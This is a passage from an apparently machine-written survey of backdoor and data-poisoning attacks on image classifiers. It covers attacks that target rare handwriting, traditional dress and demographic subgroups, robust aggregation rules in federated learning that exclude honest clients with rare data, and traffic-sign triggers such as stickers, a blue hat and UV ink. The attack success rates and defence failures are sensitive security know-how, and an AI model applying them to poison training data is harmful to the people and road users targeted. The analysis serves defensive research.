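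Some sevens already look rather like ones, so this attack requires a smaller change than making a model label a plane as a truck. That may partly explain why Dao and colleagues later found the handwriting backdoor much stronger than the aircraft one.

According to the paper's appendix, the test set is the 1,000-image ARDIS test set. If these images cover all ten digits evenly, only about 100 are sevens. The peak success rates that Dao and colleagues report for handwriting are all whole percentages, as 100 test images would produce.

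### People in Cretan costume

For the second task, the group downloaded 167 photographs of people in the traditional dress of Crete. According to the appendix, 67 went into the training set and 33 into the test set, which leaves 67 unaccounted for. Rotated copies brought the totals to 268 and 132, so three quarters of the pictures show people sideways or upside down. Few cameras in use would record people that way, and only 33 test photographs are upright.

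The attacker gave all the training photographs one label, drawn at random from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The model had been trained on ImageNet before the attack. Ten of the 1,000 clients took part in each round, and the attacker joined every fourth round. If the server had picked clients at random, the attacker would have needed to control about 25 of them, or 2.5%, to appear that often. This is more than the 0.5–1% that the paper's introduction gives as sufficient for its attacks.

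Someone who adds a trigger mark to an input usually wants the error, but when the trigger is traditional dress or a style of handwriting, the error harms the people who carry the trigger. They set it off by dressing or writing as they always do, possibly long after the attacker has left, and have no reason to suspect that anything about them is a trigger.

Wang and colleagues present the costume task as an example of failures that affect "specific ethnic groups", but wearing a costume is different from belonging to an ethnic group. A tourist wearing the costume would presumably set off the backdoor, while most Cretans, in everyday clothes, would not. The experiment shows that a model can learn a false label for a style of dress from a few dozen photographs, but not whether it could learn one for people's faces. The result would be more relevant to a group whose members wear something distinctive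 every day, such as a turban.

ImageNet is also an odd dataset for testing harm to people, because nearly all its classes are objects and animals. The right label for a person in Cretan dress is unclear.

### Poisoning a chosen group

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that directly target groups defined by race and age. The models were trained on one pooled dataset, not through federated learning. The attacker could only add examples to the pool and did not know the model's weights or the other training data, but had a separate sample from the same source.

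The group measured two things:

target damage = error on the chosen group after the attack − error on it before

collateral damage = the same difference for everybody else

The attacker can choose a group using annotations, such as "Asian, aged 30 to 45". Without annotations, the attacker can train its own network, run its sample through it, and use a clustering algorithm to sort the last layer's outputs into 100 groups of similar examples. In the basic attack, the attacker then adds members of the chosen group to the training data, all with the same wrong label.

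The table shows target damage, in percentage points, when the attacker added two false examples for every genuine member of the group. On UTKFace, a collection of faces, the model classified people as men or women. On Adult, a dataset of census-style records, it predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

| Data and model | Groups from | Worst group | Average of worst five |
|---|---|---|---|
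| UTKFace, last layer trained | Annotations | 40.0 | 19.2 |
| UTKFace, last layer trained | Clusters | 55.6 | 33.5 |
| UTKFace, all layers trained | Clusters | 45.5 | 43.2 |
| Adult | Annotations | 25.0 | 19.5 |
| Adult | Clusters | 66.7 | 36.7 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | Clusters | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10, large network | Clusters | 74.2 | 62.7 |

Collateral damage was much smaller. With one false example per genuine member, it averaged 2.9% for the UTKFace model with all layers trained and at most 1.4% for the other models in the table.

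These are the worst-hit groups out of many, and picking the worst results from small groups exaggerates the typical damage. An attacker who hates a particular group cannot switch to an easier target. The attacker also knew what type of network the victim used. When the researchers built the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network from the victim's, the damage to the worst groups fell to about 16 points.

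In the tests on annotated groups, accuracy on Black women with a high school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7% in the income task. In the face task, accuracy on Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%, although the model received only pixels, with no race or age labels. This last group was probably tiny, because the worst-affected annotated group lost exactly 40 points at all three attack sizes, as it would if the model misclassified two faces out of five. White people aged 30 to 45 lost 15.2 points, so the attack doesn't work only on minorities. But the size of the attack depends on the size of the group, which means small groups can be targeted with smaller attacks.

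Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on defences, using Feldman's model of data as a mixture of groups. Suppose there are two labels, and a learner chooses each group's label using only that group's examples. If 50,000 examples fall into 100 groups, the smallest group has at most 500. If an attacker adds as many examples with the opposite label, the evidence for the two labels is equal, and no algorithm can determine from those examples which label is correct.

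Real networks do not handle each group entirely separately. Even with two false examples for each genuine one, no group's accuracy dropped to zero. The proof also does not account for people, who the researchers suggest could expose such an attack with a diverse, carefully annotated validation set if they know which groups to include. Automatic filters that discard suspicious training examples gave uneven results on UTKFace. One filter, TRIM, reduced the damage to one cluster from 48 points to zero, but the damage to another was 26 points with TRIM and 24 without any defence.

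Later work has kept this definition of the attack. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places it between attacks on a few known examples and attacks on a model's overall accuracy, because the attacker targets a whole distribution of inputs, including unseen ones. Jagielski and colleagues had expected groups on which the model is already unsure to be easier targets. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) examines how susceptibility differs between groups.

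### Groups that models fail without an attacker

In 2015 Google Photos labelled photographs of two Black people as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the service from using the label. Nobody had attacked the system, but Wang and colleagues mention reports of offensive labels like this one as a sign of what an attacker could plant deliberately.

A single incident doesn't reveal how often a model fails a group. For pedestrians there are measurements. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight detectors on 8,311 street photographs and counted the people each one missed. These are the average miss rates from the revised version of 2024:

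| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 43.89% | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Men | 20.32% | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Women | 21.52% | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Lighter skin | 30.15% | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Darker skin | 29.71% | 27.16% | 44.01% |

The gap for children is large, and it is statistically significant in 30 of the 32 detector-dataset combinations. The gap between women and men is significant only at night. The average gap for skin tone is not significant. Three detectors did show a significant difference, but they missed lighter-skinned people more often.

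The study is often cited for its first version's finding that detection was less accurate for darker-skinned pedestrians. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) announced that version, and Pesquisa FAPESP's *Greater risk of being hit* reports its finding that detection was 7.52% more accurate for people with light skin. The revised version replaces this with a difference of 0.44 points in favour of darker skin. The question remains open, because Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, cite earlier work in which precision in low light was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people. But the evidence on pedestrians is much firmer for age than for skin tone.

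For faces, the latest evidence does point to skin tone and ethnicity. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) found that a face detector did notably worse on Black people's faces. They also retrained it with one ethnic group left out at a time, and leaving out Black people increased the disparity most, which is direct evidence that missing data can widen a gap. Such data is often missing. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to estimate skin tones in several widely used face datasets and found no significant presence of the darker half of a ten-step scale in any of them. *FHIBE*, which describes a benchmark for measuring bias, reports that models tended to do better on younger and lighter-skinned people, though this varied with the model and the task.

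These errors also have causes other than missing data. Li and colleagues suspect that detectors miss children partly because children are small and take up few pixels, a problem that more photographs of children would not change. Khoshkdahan and colleagues examined about 195,000 pedestrians and found that detectors did worse on people with straight elbows, who make up 74.7% of that dataset. If the training data had a similar mix, the detectors did worse on the more common pose. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) indicates that even when a vehicle detects pedestrians correctly, it may treat them unequally in deciding whether to stop.

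### Telling a planted error from a gap in the data

An operator who finds that a model fails some group needs to know why. If the training data included too few examples from that group, the operator should collect more. If somebody planted the error, the operator should also find the dishonest client and perhaps return to an earlier model.

The pattern of wrong answers is one clue to whether an error was planted. If an attacker gives every training example of a group the same false label, the model should give that label to most of the group's inputs. A model that was merely trained on too few examples of the group will usually make different mistakes on different pictures.

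This rule suits the costume task well because the attacker chose at random from 999 wrong labels, so the chosen label probably had nothing to do with clothes. An untampered model might label a Cretan costume as a cloak or a poncho, but it would be unlikely to repeatedly label costumes as, for example, teapots.

Checking whether a group's errors share one wrong label works poorly for the handwriting task. A model that has never seen a priest's seven may well read it as a one even without tampering, and one is also the attacker's target label. Suppose an auditor finds ten errors in a group, eight of them with the same wrong label. If an untampered model would give that label in 30% of its errors, eight or more matches would occur by chance in about one audit out of 600, so the result is strong evidence of an attack. If it would give that label in 80% of its errors, as it might with sevens and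 ones, eight or more would occur in two audits out of three, and the result is almost worthless as evidence.

The auditor therefore needs to know which mistakes an untampered model would make. The auditor can find out by training a reference model on trusted data without the group, much as Moussi and colleagues did for another purpose. If the reference model makes the same mistakes at the same rate, missing data is enough to explain them. Measuring the share of the group's errors that go to one label, rather than the share of all its inputs, also helps. The aircraft backdoor that Dao and colleagues tested under plain averaging worked on just under half of the planes, so a search for a label that most of the group receives would have missed it.

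In some systems, each input has only one possible wrong answer. The face and income tasks of Jagielski and colleagues have two labels each, so every error goes to the one wrong label, with or without an attacker. Li and colleagues counted only missed pedestrians as errors, so the rule does not help with the best-measured gaps in driving systems either.

An attacker can also avoid the pattern by using several wrong labels. Wang and colleagues point out that their methods extend to untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label will do. Spreading the errors across labels may make the backdoor harder to plant, but Wang and colleagues did not test this on the costumes.

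Errors without an attacker can be just as concentrated. The Google Photos label was a single, specific mistake. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) tested five emotion-recognition models on children and found that the errors clustered on certain kinds of face. The paper's hypothesis is that the adult training data rarely showed a wide-open mouth except in surprise, which would push the errors towards one label. An honest client that misunderstood a category and mislabelled it every time would also produce the same pattern as an attacker, and the model's answers would not show whether the mislabelling was deliberate.

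In federated learning, the operator can also check when the error began, because the server can keep the global model from every round, even under secure aggregation. An accuracy gap caused by missing data is usually present from the start and often narrows as the model improves. If the model used to label a group correctly and then settled on one wrong answer within a few dozen rounds, an attack is more likely. This check doesn't help if the attacker takes part from the first round, because there is then no such change to find.

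## Honest clients with rare data: how defences exclude them

An honest client with correctly labelled pictures of a rare group can fill a gap in the model's training data and counteract a backdoor aimed at that group, but only if the server accepts the client's updates. In 2020 Wang and colleagues ran three experiments on how defences affect such clients.

### Ten clients with Southwest photographs

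The first experiment used the aircraft task, with 200 clients. Ten took part in each round, and an attacker took part every tenth round. The group divided the Southwest photographs between the attacker and ten honest clients, whose photographs were correctly labelled "airplane". They counted how often the server accepted each client's updates.

Krum, which adopts the single update closest to its neighbours, never chose one from any of these eleven clients. In a run of 500 rounds, ten clients out of 200 would supply about 25 of the chosen updates if their data made no difference, so zero is too few to be chance. The absence of a single client would mean little, because Krum passes over nine clients in ten anyway.

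According to the preprint, Multi-Krum accepted some of the ten clients' updates, but only when several of the ten appeared in the same round, because it rejects too few updates per round to exclude them all. With ten such clients among 200, each shares a round with at least one of the others in about 35% of the rounds it appears in, but this can't happen when only one client has that kind of data.

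### One client with WOW aircraft

In the second experiment, 91 honest clients took part in every round, each with its own random share of CIFAR-10. One of them also held 588 pictures of WOW planes, correctly labelled. A single attacker trained on mislabelled Southwest planes for 50 rounds in a row.

The group measured fairness by the accuracy parity ratio:

accuracy parity ratio = lowest client accuracy / highest client accuracy

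Each client's accuracy is the model's accuracy on that client's data. The ratio is 1 if the model is equally accurate for every client and 0 if it gets everything wrong for any client. Suppose a model classifies 80% of ordinary pictures correctly but misclassifies every WOW plane. The WOW client has about 550 ordinary pictures besides its 588 planes, so its accuracy is 39% and the ratio is about 0.39/0.80, or 0.48. A model that is right only 10% of the time for every client also has a ratio of 1, so the ratio doesn't measure overall accuracy.

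With Krum, the backdoor's success rate stayed low, but the model could not classify the WOW planes and the ratio was poor. Without a defence, the ratio was better, but the backdoor succeeded. The paper shows the ratios only as curves.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Krum rejected the WOW client because its model differed too much from the others. That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because Krum adopts only one of 92 updates per round. Even a random choice would miss a given client in all 50 rounds 58% of the time. Plain averaging uses every client in every round, so comparing Krum with it favours their conclusion. Multi-Krum would have been a better test.

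The extra pictures also doubled the client's data, and according to the preprint, clients with more data tend to send larger updates. A control client with 588 extra pictures of ordinary planes would have shown whether the content or the number of extra pictures made the client's update unusual. This objection applies less to the first experiment. If the eleven clients shared the 784 Southwest training images equally, each added about 70 to an average of 250 ordinary pictures.

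### Noise and the cost of privacy

In the third experiment, the server added random noise to the global model, in the same setting as the first. More noise weakened the backdoor, but it also lowered accuracy on the whole test set and on CIFAR-10's own aeroplanes, and accuracy on Southwest planes fell even more. A weaker backdoor should have made it easier for the model to label Southwest planes correctly, so the noise evidently harmed the model's ability to recognise them more than weakening the backdoor helped. The paper again gives curves without exact figures.

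Differentially private training has a similar effect on small groups. It limits how much each example can change the model and adds noise to every training step. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) attributes the higher error of underrepresented groups to the size of their distinguishing features, their share of the data, and the limit, which has a stronger effect on groups whose examples would otherwise cause larger changes. A rare picture that the model still gets wrong would cause a large change, so the limit reduces its influence more.

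Researchers disagree about how much of this loss is avoidable. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) re-examines an earlier argument that it arises mainly when researchers reuse settings chosen for non-private training. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, found some support for both sides. Their ten clients trained a detector for nine kinds of network attack, and the server combined the clients' updates by taking the median. With strong privacy and unadjusted settings, the F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell to 0.007. Better settings raised it to 0.738, compared with 0.954 without privacy.

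A gap between common and rare attacks remained after this tuning. The ratio of the lowest detection rate to the highest was 0.750 without privacy and 0.205 with it. But the rarest kind of attack had only five records. The detector found one of them, and finding one more could have doubled the ratio. The server used the median in all of these runs, so they don't show how much the aggregation rule contributed.

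### Unusual updates when nobody is attacking

An attacker who labels Southwest planes "truck" and an honest client who labels them "airplane" both change weights that other clients leave mostly alone. Both updates therefore lie far from the others, and Krum scores updates only by their distance from one another. The two clients differ in their labels, which the server never receives.

Other measures have the same weakness. *FedPCA* (2025) compares clients by their loss, the error that training minimises, and finds high loss both in clients with rare data and in clients with wrong labels. Methods designed for fairness give high-loss clients more weight, which increases the influence of wrong labels, while methods designed for robustness give them less weight and so neglect rare data. *FedSV* (2025), which scores clients by their contribution to the model's performance, acknowledges that honest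 clients with very uneven data can be mistaken for malicious ones.

Honest clients bear the cost even if no attacker ever appears. *BOBA* (2022) had already found that models trained with Krum or the median failed completely on some classes when every client was honest. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured the cost on real medical data, including skin images from six centres. The table shows accuracy averaged over the diagnoses, with no attacker present and every centre given equal weight at the outset:

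| Aggregation rule | All centres | Worst-served centre |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 49.6% | 43.8% |
| Centred clipping | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 48.0% | 36.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5% | 39.5% |
| Median | 44.3% | 37.1% |
| Geometric median | 44.2% | 37.8% |
| Krum | 23.2% | 17.7% |

Multi-Krum cost only 1.6 points overall but seven at the worst-served centre, and it ignored one of the six centres entirely.

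Defences can exclude large clients as well as small ones. In Malkani's heart-disease data, the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, sent the most distant updates and lost influence. On the skin images, the same happened to the largest centre, which held 53.4% of the images but received less than half of an equal share of influence under the median. The smallest centre gained, and its accuracy rose from 76.6% under plain averaging to 91.3% under the geometric median. Weighting centres by how much data they held did not solve the problem, because the largest centre then had more than half the weight and determined the weighted median alone.

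Exclusion can seriously harm a client. When Malkani left one centre out of training, accuracy on its own patients fell by up to 42 points on the skin images. A defence may also wrongly reject the same clients repeatedly. The defence in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) records how suspicious each client's updates looked in earlier rounds and uses this record when it ranks the client later. A bad record can't cause a rejection by itself, but it could count repeatedly against an honest client whose data is always unusual. A low average rate of wrong rejections can hide this pattern. If a server with 200 clients always rejects the same honest one, its rate is only half a percent.

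Centred clipping, which shortens updates that lie far from a reference point, did almost no harm in the table. Malkani recommends it for small groups of hospitals, but tested it against attacks that damage the whole model. Norm clipping, a related method, has done little to stop edge-case backdoors. A rule mild enough to keep an honest client's unusual update may also keep an attacker's update.

### Per-client models

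One response is to let each client adapt the shared model to its own data, instead of having every client use the same model. The WOW client could then train its own copy to recognise WOW planes even if the server had rejected all its updates. This would not help an airport that handles WOW planes but has no labelled pictures of them.

Researchers also hoped that this local training would erase backdoors. *DCInject* (2026) notes that the training can weaken the effect of added marks, but that backdoors can survive if they use natural features of a class. An edge-case backdoor relies on such features, and a client without the rare pictures has nothing to correct it with. The paper's attack alters the images, so it does not establish how well per-client models handle rare natural inputs.

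### Clustering clients before filtering

A server could instead group clients with similar updates and look for outliers within each group. Ten clients with Southwest planes might then form their own group, but the attacker might join it, and a lone WOW client would still have nobody to be compared with.

Recent methods instead mostly use clustering to separate honest clients from attackers. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) groups clients by how well their models do on trusted data held by the server. It reports stable training with up to half the clients malicious, but all clients had similar data, so it did not test honest clients whose data differ from the rest. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) uses a separate network to reproduce each model's internal responses and clusters clients by the reproduction error. In the worst case it wrongly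 excluded less than 1% of honest clients, but the paper gives no separate rate for those with rare pictures.

Abacha, Teo and Wu (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, try to reduce the harm done when a defence wrongly rejects an honest client. Their server replaces a rejected update with a scaled-down one from a similar client that it trusts. FedSurrogate wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of honest clients, compared with 31–32% for the nearest comparably effective defence. The replacement keeps training stable, but it can't supply information found only in the rejected client's data. For the WOW client, the replacement would come from a client with no images of WOW planes.

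### Judging behaviour instead of distance

The server can easily tell the attacker from the honest client if it has a few pictures of Southwest planes, because the attacker's model classifies them as "truck" and the honest client's as "airplane". Without such pictures, the server has to rely on indirect signs.

Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, run 64 images through each returned model and examine how much its internal responses vary. They argue that a backdoor must work reliably round after round, which makes the responses of malicious models unusually uniform. Across nine attacks, backdoor accuracy averaged about 1.67%. That average doesn't measure how the method handles rare natural inputs, and an honest client whose pictures nearly all show one subject might also return a model with uniform responses. The method in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning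 via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) also compares internal responses, and it kept attack success below 5% on five datasets, with both even and uneven data. These results don't separate out honest clients with rare examples.

The choice of triggers limits much of this evidence. *Color Matters* (2026) observes that researchers still test most defences against a narrow range of fixed trigger marks. A defence can do well on these tests without having to distinguish a mislabelled image of a rare plane from a correctly labelled one.

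### Fairness-aware aggregation

Some methods build fairness into the aggregation rule. In q-fair learning, each client multiplies its update by its loss raised to a power q, so that clients on whose data the model performs poorly have more influence. With q = 1, a client with a loss of 2 sends an update twice as long as it otherwise would. An attacker can also enlarge its update, and the server can't tell from the length alone whether a long update came from an attacker or from an honest client with a high loss.

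*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 20 trusted, labelled examples per class. The server computes the update that each class would produce, then tries to reproduce each client's update as a weighted sum of these reference updates. It first rejects updates that need implausibly large weights, then those with the largest remainder that no weighted sum can reproduce. A screen based on update length alone rejected 22–36% of the worst-served fifth of honest submissions. FUSE rejected 0–9.7% of that fifth and removed 86–99.8% of the malicious submissions.

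The theory assumes that clients differ only in how many examples of each class they hold, and that an aeroplane looks much the same everywhere. WOW planes break this assumption. Suppose the reference update is (1, 0, 0) for "airplane" and (0, 1, 0) for "truck", where the third number represents a feature found only on rare planes. An honest client might send (1, 0, 1) and an attacker (0, 1, 1). Each leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 1), whose squared length is half that of the full update, so FUSE would give both the same score. Sun, Liu and colleagues examined other differences between clients separately, but their main tests used uneven class shares and attacks on overall accuracy, not rare natural inputs or backdoors.

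Their results also show the harm of overestimating the number of attackers. When the server allowed for four malicious updates per round and there were none, it rejected honest clients' updates instead. Accuracy hardly changed, but in the worst case the share of fairness weight that passed the screening fell from 84% to 61%.

*Fairis* (2026) measures fairness directly and weights clients by their fairness scores. It targets attackers who make a model unfair while keeping its accuracy normal. Distance-based rules do not measure this unfairness. A fairness score would help against an edge-case backdoor only if it covered the affected group.

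## Traffic-sign recognition: stop signs with an added object

The usual test data for traffic signs is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), whose makers deliberately left out the rarest signs. Backdoor experiments have also typically used familiar signs. Researchers add an object to a sign, such as a sticky note or a small hat, and train the model to misread the altered sign.

### What the German benchmark leaves out

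To make GTSRB, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012, *Man vs. Computer*) filmed about ten hours of daytime driving in Germany in 2010 and labelled 2,416 physical signs of 70 kinds. They then dropped signs with fewer than 30 images and kinds with fewer than nine signs, and kept 30 images of each remaining sign. This left 51,840 images of about 1,700 signs in 43 classes. The dataset excludes the other 27 kinds because they appeared too rarely on the roads filmed.

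The remaining classes also vary widely in size. According to *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023), some have over 2,000 training images and others only 200. The lower figure is consistent with the rule of nine signs per class, which gives 270 images. About three quarters of the signs went into the training set, so a class with nine signs has seven for training (210 images) and two for testing (60 images).

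A model that misread every test image of a class with 60 of the 12,630 test images would lose only about half a percentage point of accuracy. The best entry in the 2011 competition had a total error rate of 0.54%, lower than the best human tester's. Stallkamp and colleagues counted all misread images equally because they considered every sign equally important. This gives common signs more weight, and speed limits alone make up a third of the data.

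Datasets from other countries are even less balanced. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) counts 1,821 stop signs in the American LISA dataset but only two images of the 55 mph speed limit sign. *Traffic Sign Recognition Dataset and Data Augmentation* (2023) reports that 84 of the 201 classes in a Chinese dataset have fewer than ten examples.

GTSRB has no foreign signs and none introduced after 2010. Stallkamp and colleagues do not discuss temporary signs, so the benchmark does not separately measure how well a model recognizes them. Graffiti and reflections caused a few of the winning entry's errors, so the dataset includes some damaged signs, but it does not label them as damaged.

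Newer datasets fill some of these gaps. In *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues generated 500 images with simulated dirt and wear for each of 211 German signs, including some introduced in 2020. They tested the realism of these images only on the 43 classes that GTSRB also covers. For damage, *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) provides photographs of 970 British signs, each shown once undamaged and once at an inspection, but only 20 of the signs have a vandalised face.

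### Stickers on American signs

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a model that classified American traffic signs as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. Their scenario was outsourced training, not federated learning. A customer pays a dishonest outside firm to train a model, and the firm controls the whole process. The researchers digitally pasted a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note, onto training images and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

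With each of the three stickers, the model classified more than 90% of altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average clean accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the honest model's 90.0%, but for the bomb-sticker backdoor, accuracy on speed-limit signs without stickers fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

The group also put a real yellow sticky note on a stop sign near its office. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, but this test used only one sign.

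Stickers can also cause errors in a model without a backdoor. In a second version of the attack, where any wrong answer counted as success, the yellow square lowered this model's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored model's accuracy on signs with the square was 1.3%, so most of its errors came from the backdoor rather than the sticker itself.

Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that responded only when the sticker was present. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) repeated the attack and then removed neurons that ordinary signs barely activated. This reduced the attack success rate from 98% to 35% and lowered clean accuracy by about four percentage points. The result fits the linear-layer explanation, in which a backdoor uses directions that common inputs leave mostly unused. However, Liu and colleagues also built an attack that avoids this defence by making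 the backdoor use the same neurons as ordinary inputs.

### From a German model to an American one

Many developers start from a published model and retrain only its last layers, which takes less data than training a new one. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives this by retraining their backdoored classifier for American signs on Swedish signs. The new model classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the sticker. For a model retrained from one without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor still lowered accuracy on signs with the sticker, but it no longer produced a chosen wrong answer.

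Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, describe a backdoor whose target label is absent from the published model. The attacker starts with a model for German signs and picks an American sign the model has no label for, such as the American stop sign. The attacker then trains one of the inner layers to respond to any picture with a certain square mark as it would to that American sign. Because the published model still has only German labels, testing its labels does not reveal the backdoor.

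The backdoor becomes active when a developer keeps the early layers and retrains the last ones on American signs, including the attacker's chosen sign. In the main test, the retrained model gave the target label to every marked picture. Its accuracy on unmarked pictures was 85.6%, compared with 84.7% for a model built from one without the backdoor. The attack also had a 100% success rate when the researchers prepared it with their own smartphone photographs of American stop signs. With a single photograph, the average success rate was 67.1%.

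The trigger was a pattern computed for this attack. Randomly chosen patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time, so an everyday object might also work poorly. The backdoor also depends on developers leaving the early layers unchanged. In a test on faces, it disappeared when the researchers retrained any layer before the one that held it. Clients in federated averaging normally retrain all the layers, which may remove such a backdoor from a downloaded starting model.

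### A blue hat above the stop sign

*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) tests SABLE, a backdoor attack on traffic-sign recognition in federated learning. The trigger is a small blue hat just above a stop sign. An attacker could in principle attach such a hat to a real sign. The researchers used an image-editing model to add it to photographs from GTSRB.

Eight clients, two of them malicious, had 500 training images each, with more of some signs than others. Each malicious client had 100 images of stop signs with hats, along with the original photographs, and gave all the altered images the same wrong label. The paper says only that this label was a sign about priority, "e.g., a priority or yield sign". A car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign should still slow down and check for traffic, while one that mistakes it for a priority sign would act as if it had the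 right of way.

SABLE trains the model to read ordinary signs correctly and to give the target label when the hat is present. It also pushes apart the network's internal responses to each photograph with and without the hat. Because the two versions differ only in the hat, the model learns to react to the hat and ignore the background. The attack keeps the returned model close to the global model and, like Neurotoxin, mostly avoids changing weights that matter for ordinary inputs.

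The group compared SABLE with a simpler attack that trains on clean and altered signs without these extra steps. The simpler attack does not enlarge its update, so it amounts to little more than data poisoning. The table gives the results for both, together with the clean accuracy that the six honest clients reached on their own:

| Aggregation rule | Success, simpler attack | Success, SABLE | Clean accuracy, SABLE | Clean accuracy, honest clients only |
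|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 96.6% | 100.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 97.8% | 99.4% | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 63.4% | 98.4% | 92.5% | 96.3% |
| FLAME | 98.8% | 99.4% | 96.7% | 94.0% |
| FilterFL | 89.8% | 90.0% | 72.9% | 78.9% |

The simpler attack was very successful under every rule except Multi-Krum. FLAME, which rejects outliers, did not stop it at all. SABLE's extra steps therefore made a large difference only under Multi-Krum, where they also lowered clean accuracy by about four percentage points. Accuracy may have dropped because Multi-Krum accepted malicious updates in place of some from honest clients, who held different mixes of signs.

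Under averaging, the trimmed mean and FLAME, clean accuracy was slightly higher with SABLE than with the honest clients alone. Herath and colleagues attribute this to the correctly labelled signs that the malicious clients also contributed.

FilterFL, a defence from 2025, tries to identify and exclude the part of an update that carries a backdoor, without data of its own. In this test, it reduced clean accuracy to 78.9% even without an attacker, and with one it still let the backdoor through 90% of the time. In the group's other task, where sunglasses made a model label people's hair as black, FilterFL had almost no effect on clean accuracy when all clients were honest, so its settings may have been unsuitable for the sign task.

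### A quarter of all updates

These success rates come from conditions that strongly favour the attackers. Two of the eight clients were malicious and all eight took part in every round, so a quarter of all updates were malicious, compared with 1% in most of the 2020 aircraft tests. Lycklama and colleagues had found that attackers who controlled about a quarter of the clients in each round could get a backdoor past norm clipping even when it targeted common digits. The high success rates for the hat may therefore be due more to the number of attackers than to the choice of trigger.

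Herath and colleagues varied the attackers' share only in the face task, where attack success rose as the share increased from 10% to 40%. A 25% share may be realistic in a small consortium of vehicle makers, but in a group of eight, two members would have to cooperate or an intruder would have to take over both. That share would be much harder to reach in a large fleet where each car is a client.

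The group measured success over the last ten rounds of training, while the attackers were still taking part. It did not report how long the backdoor would last under honest training alone. The honest clients had ordinary stop signs but presumably none with blue hats, which suggests that the backdoor might fade slowly.

The task may also have been easier than the full benchmark, which has 43 classes. Herath and colleagues describe the overall mix of classes as balanced. If the 4,000 images were split equally among all 43 classes, each would have about 93, but the attackers altered 200 stop signs. The experiment must therefore have used fewer classes, included extra stop signs or added the altered images on top of the 4,000. Herath and colleagues do not specify which.

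Another uncertainty is whether the altered training and test images showed the same physical signs, which would make the test easier than it looks. GTSRB contains 30 images of each physical sign, many of them nearly identical, so Stallkamp and colleagues put all images of a sign in either the training set or the test set. Herath and colleagues report that they used different photographs to make the altered training and test images, but not whether those photographs showed different signs.

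The same image-editing model produced the hats in both sets. Such a model can leave traces that people don't notice, and a network may learn to react to those instead of the hat. The group could have checked this with stop signs that the editing model had processed without adding a hat. The group also did not report how often an honestly trained model misreads signs with hats, although Gu and colleagues had made this comparison for stickers.

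Even a real hat might not appear in the image that the classifier receives. GTSRB images show the sign plus a margin of 10% (at least five pixels), so a sign 50 pixels high has a five-pixel strip above it. The winning entry in 2011 removed the margin before classifying, so an object entirely above the sign would not have reached its classifier. The trigger's success on a vehicle therefore depends partly on how tightly the vehicle's software crops each sign.

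### Ink on real signs

*FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a trigger on physical signs. The trigger is a heart drawn in fluorescent ink, which is invisible until someone shines ultraviolet light on it, so the attacker can decide when the error occurs. Cropping does not remove the heart because it is on the face of the sign.

The researchers photographed signs with the ink lit up from five metres away, taking 104 photographs. They tested four models, two that locate objects in an image and two that also answer questions about it. The attacks aimed to make a model miss a sign, mistake a blank board for a sign, or mistake another sign for a stop sign. They succeeded in at least 94% of the photographs for every combination of model, training data and goal.

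The attack succeeded much less often at distances over 20 metres, because the sign took up too little of the image. Yuan and colleagues argue that this does not reduce the danger, since a car acts on a sign only when it is close. However, a car at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in about 1.5 seconds. If it has already read the sign correctly from further away, its reaction will depend on how its software handles the conflicting readings.

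FIGhost provides much stronger evidence than SABLE that a trigger can work through a camera. But the attacker in FIGhost controls all of the training and publishes the finished model, so the study does not show that one client among many could plant the backdoor. SABLE tests federated training, but Herath and colleagues leave tests with physical hats for future work.

Yuan and colleagues also list earlier studies that used stickers, traffic cones, footballs, balloons and laser pointers. They point out that a visible object affects every passing vehicle until someone removes it, which makes the attack hard to control and easier to notice. A blue hat on a stop sign has the same drawbacks.

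### When the sign itself is rare

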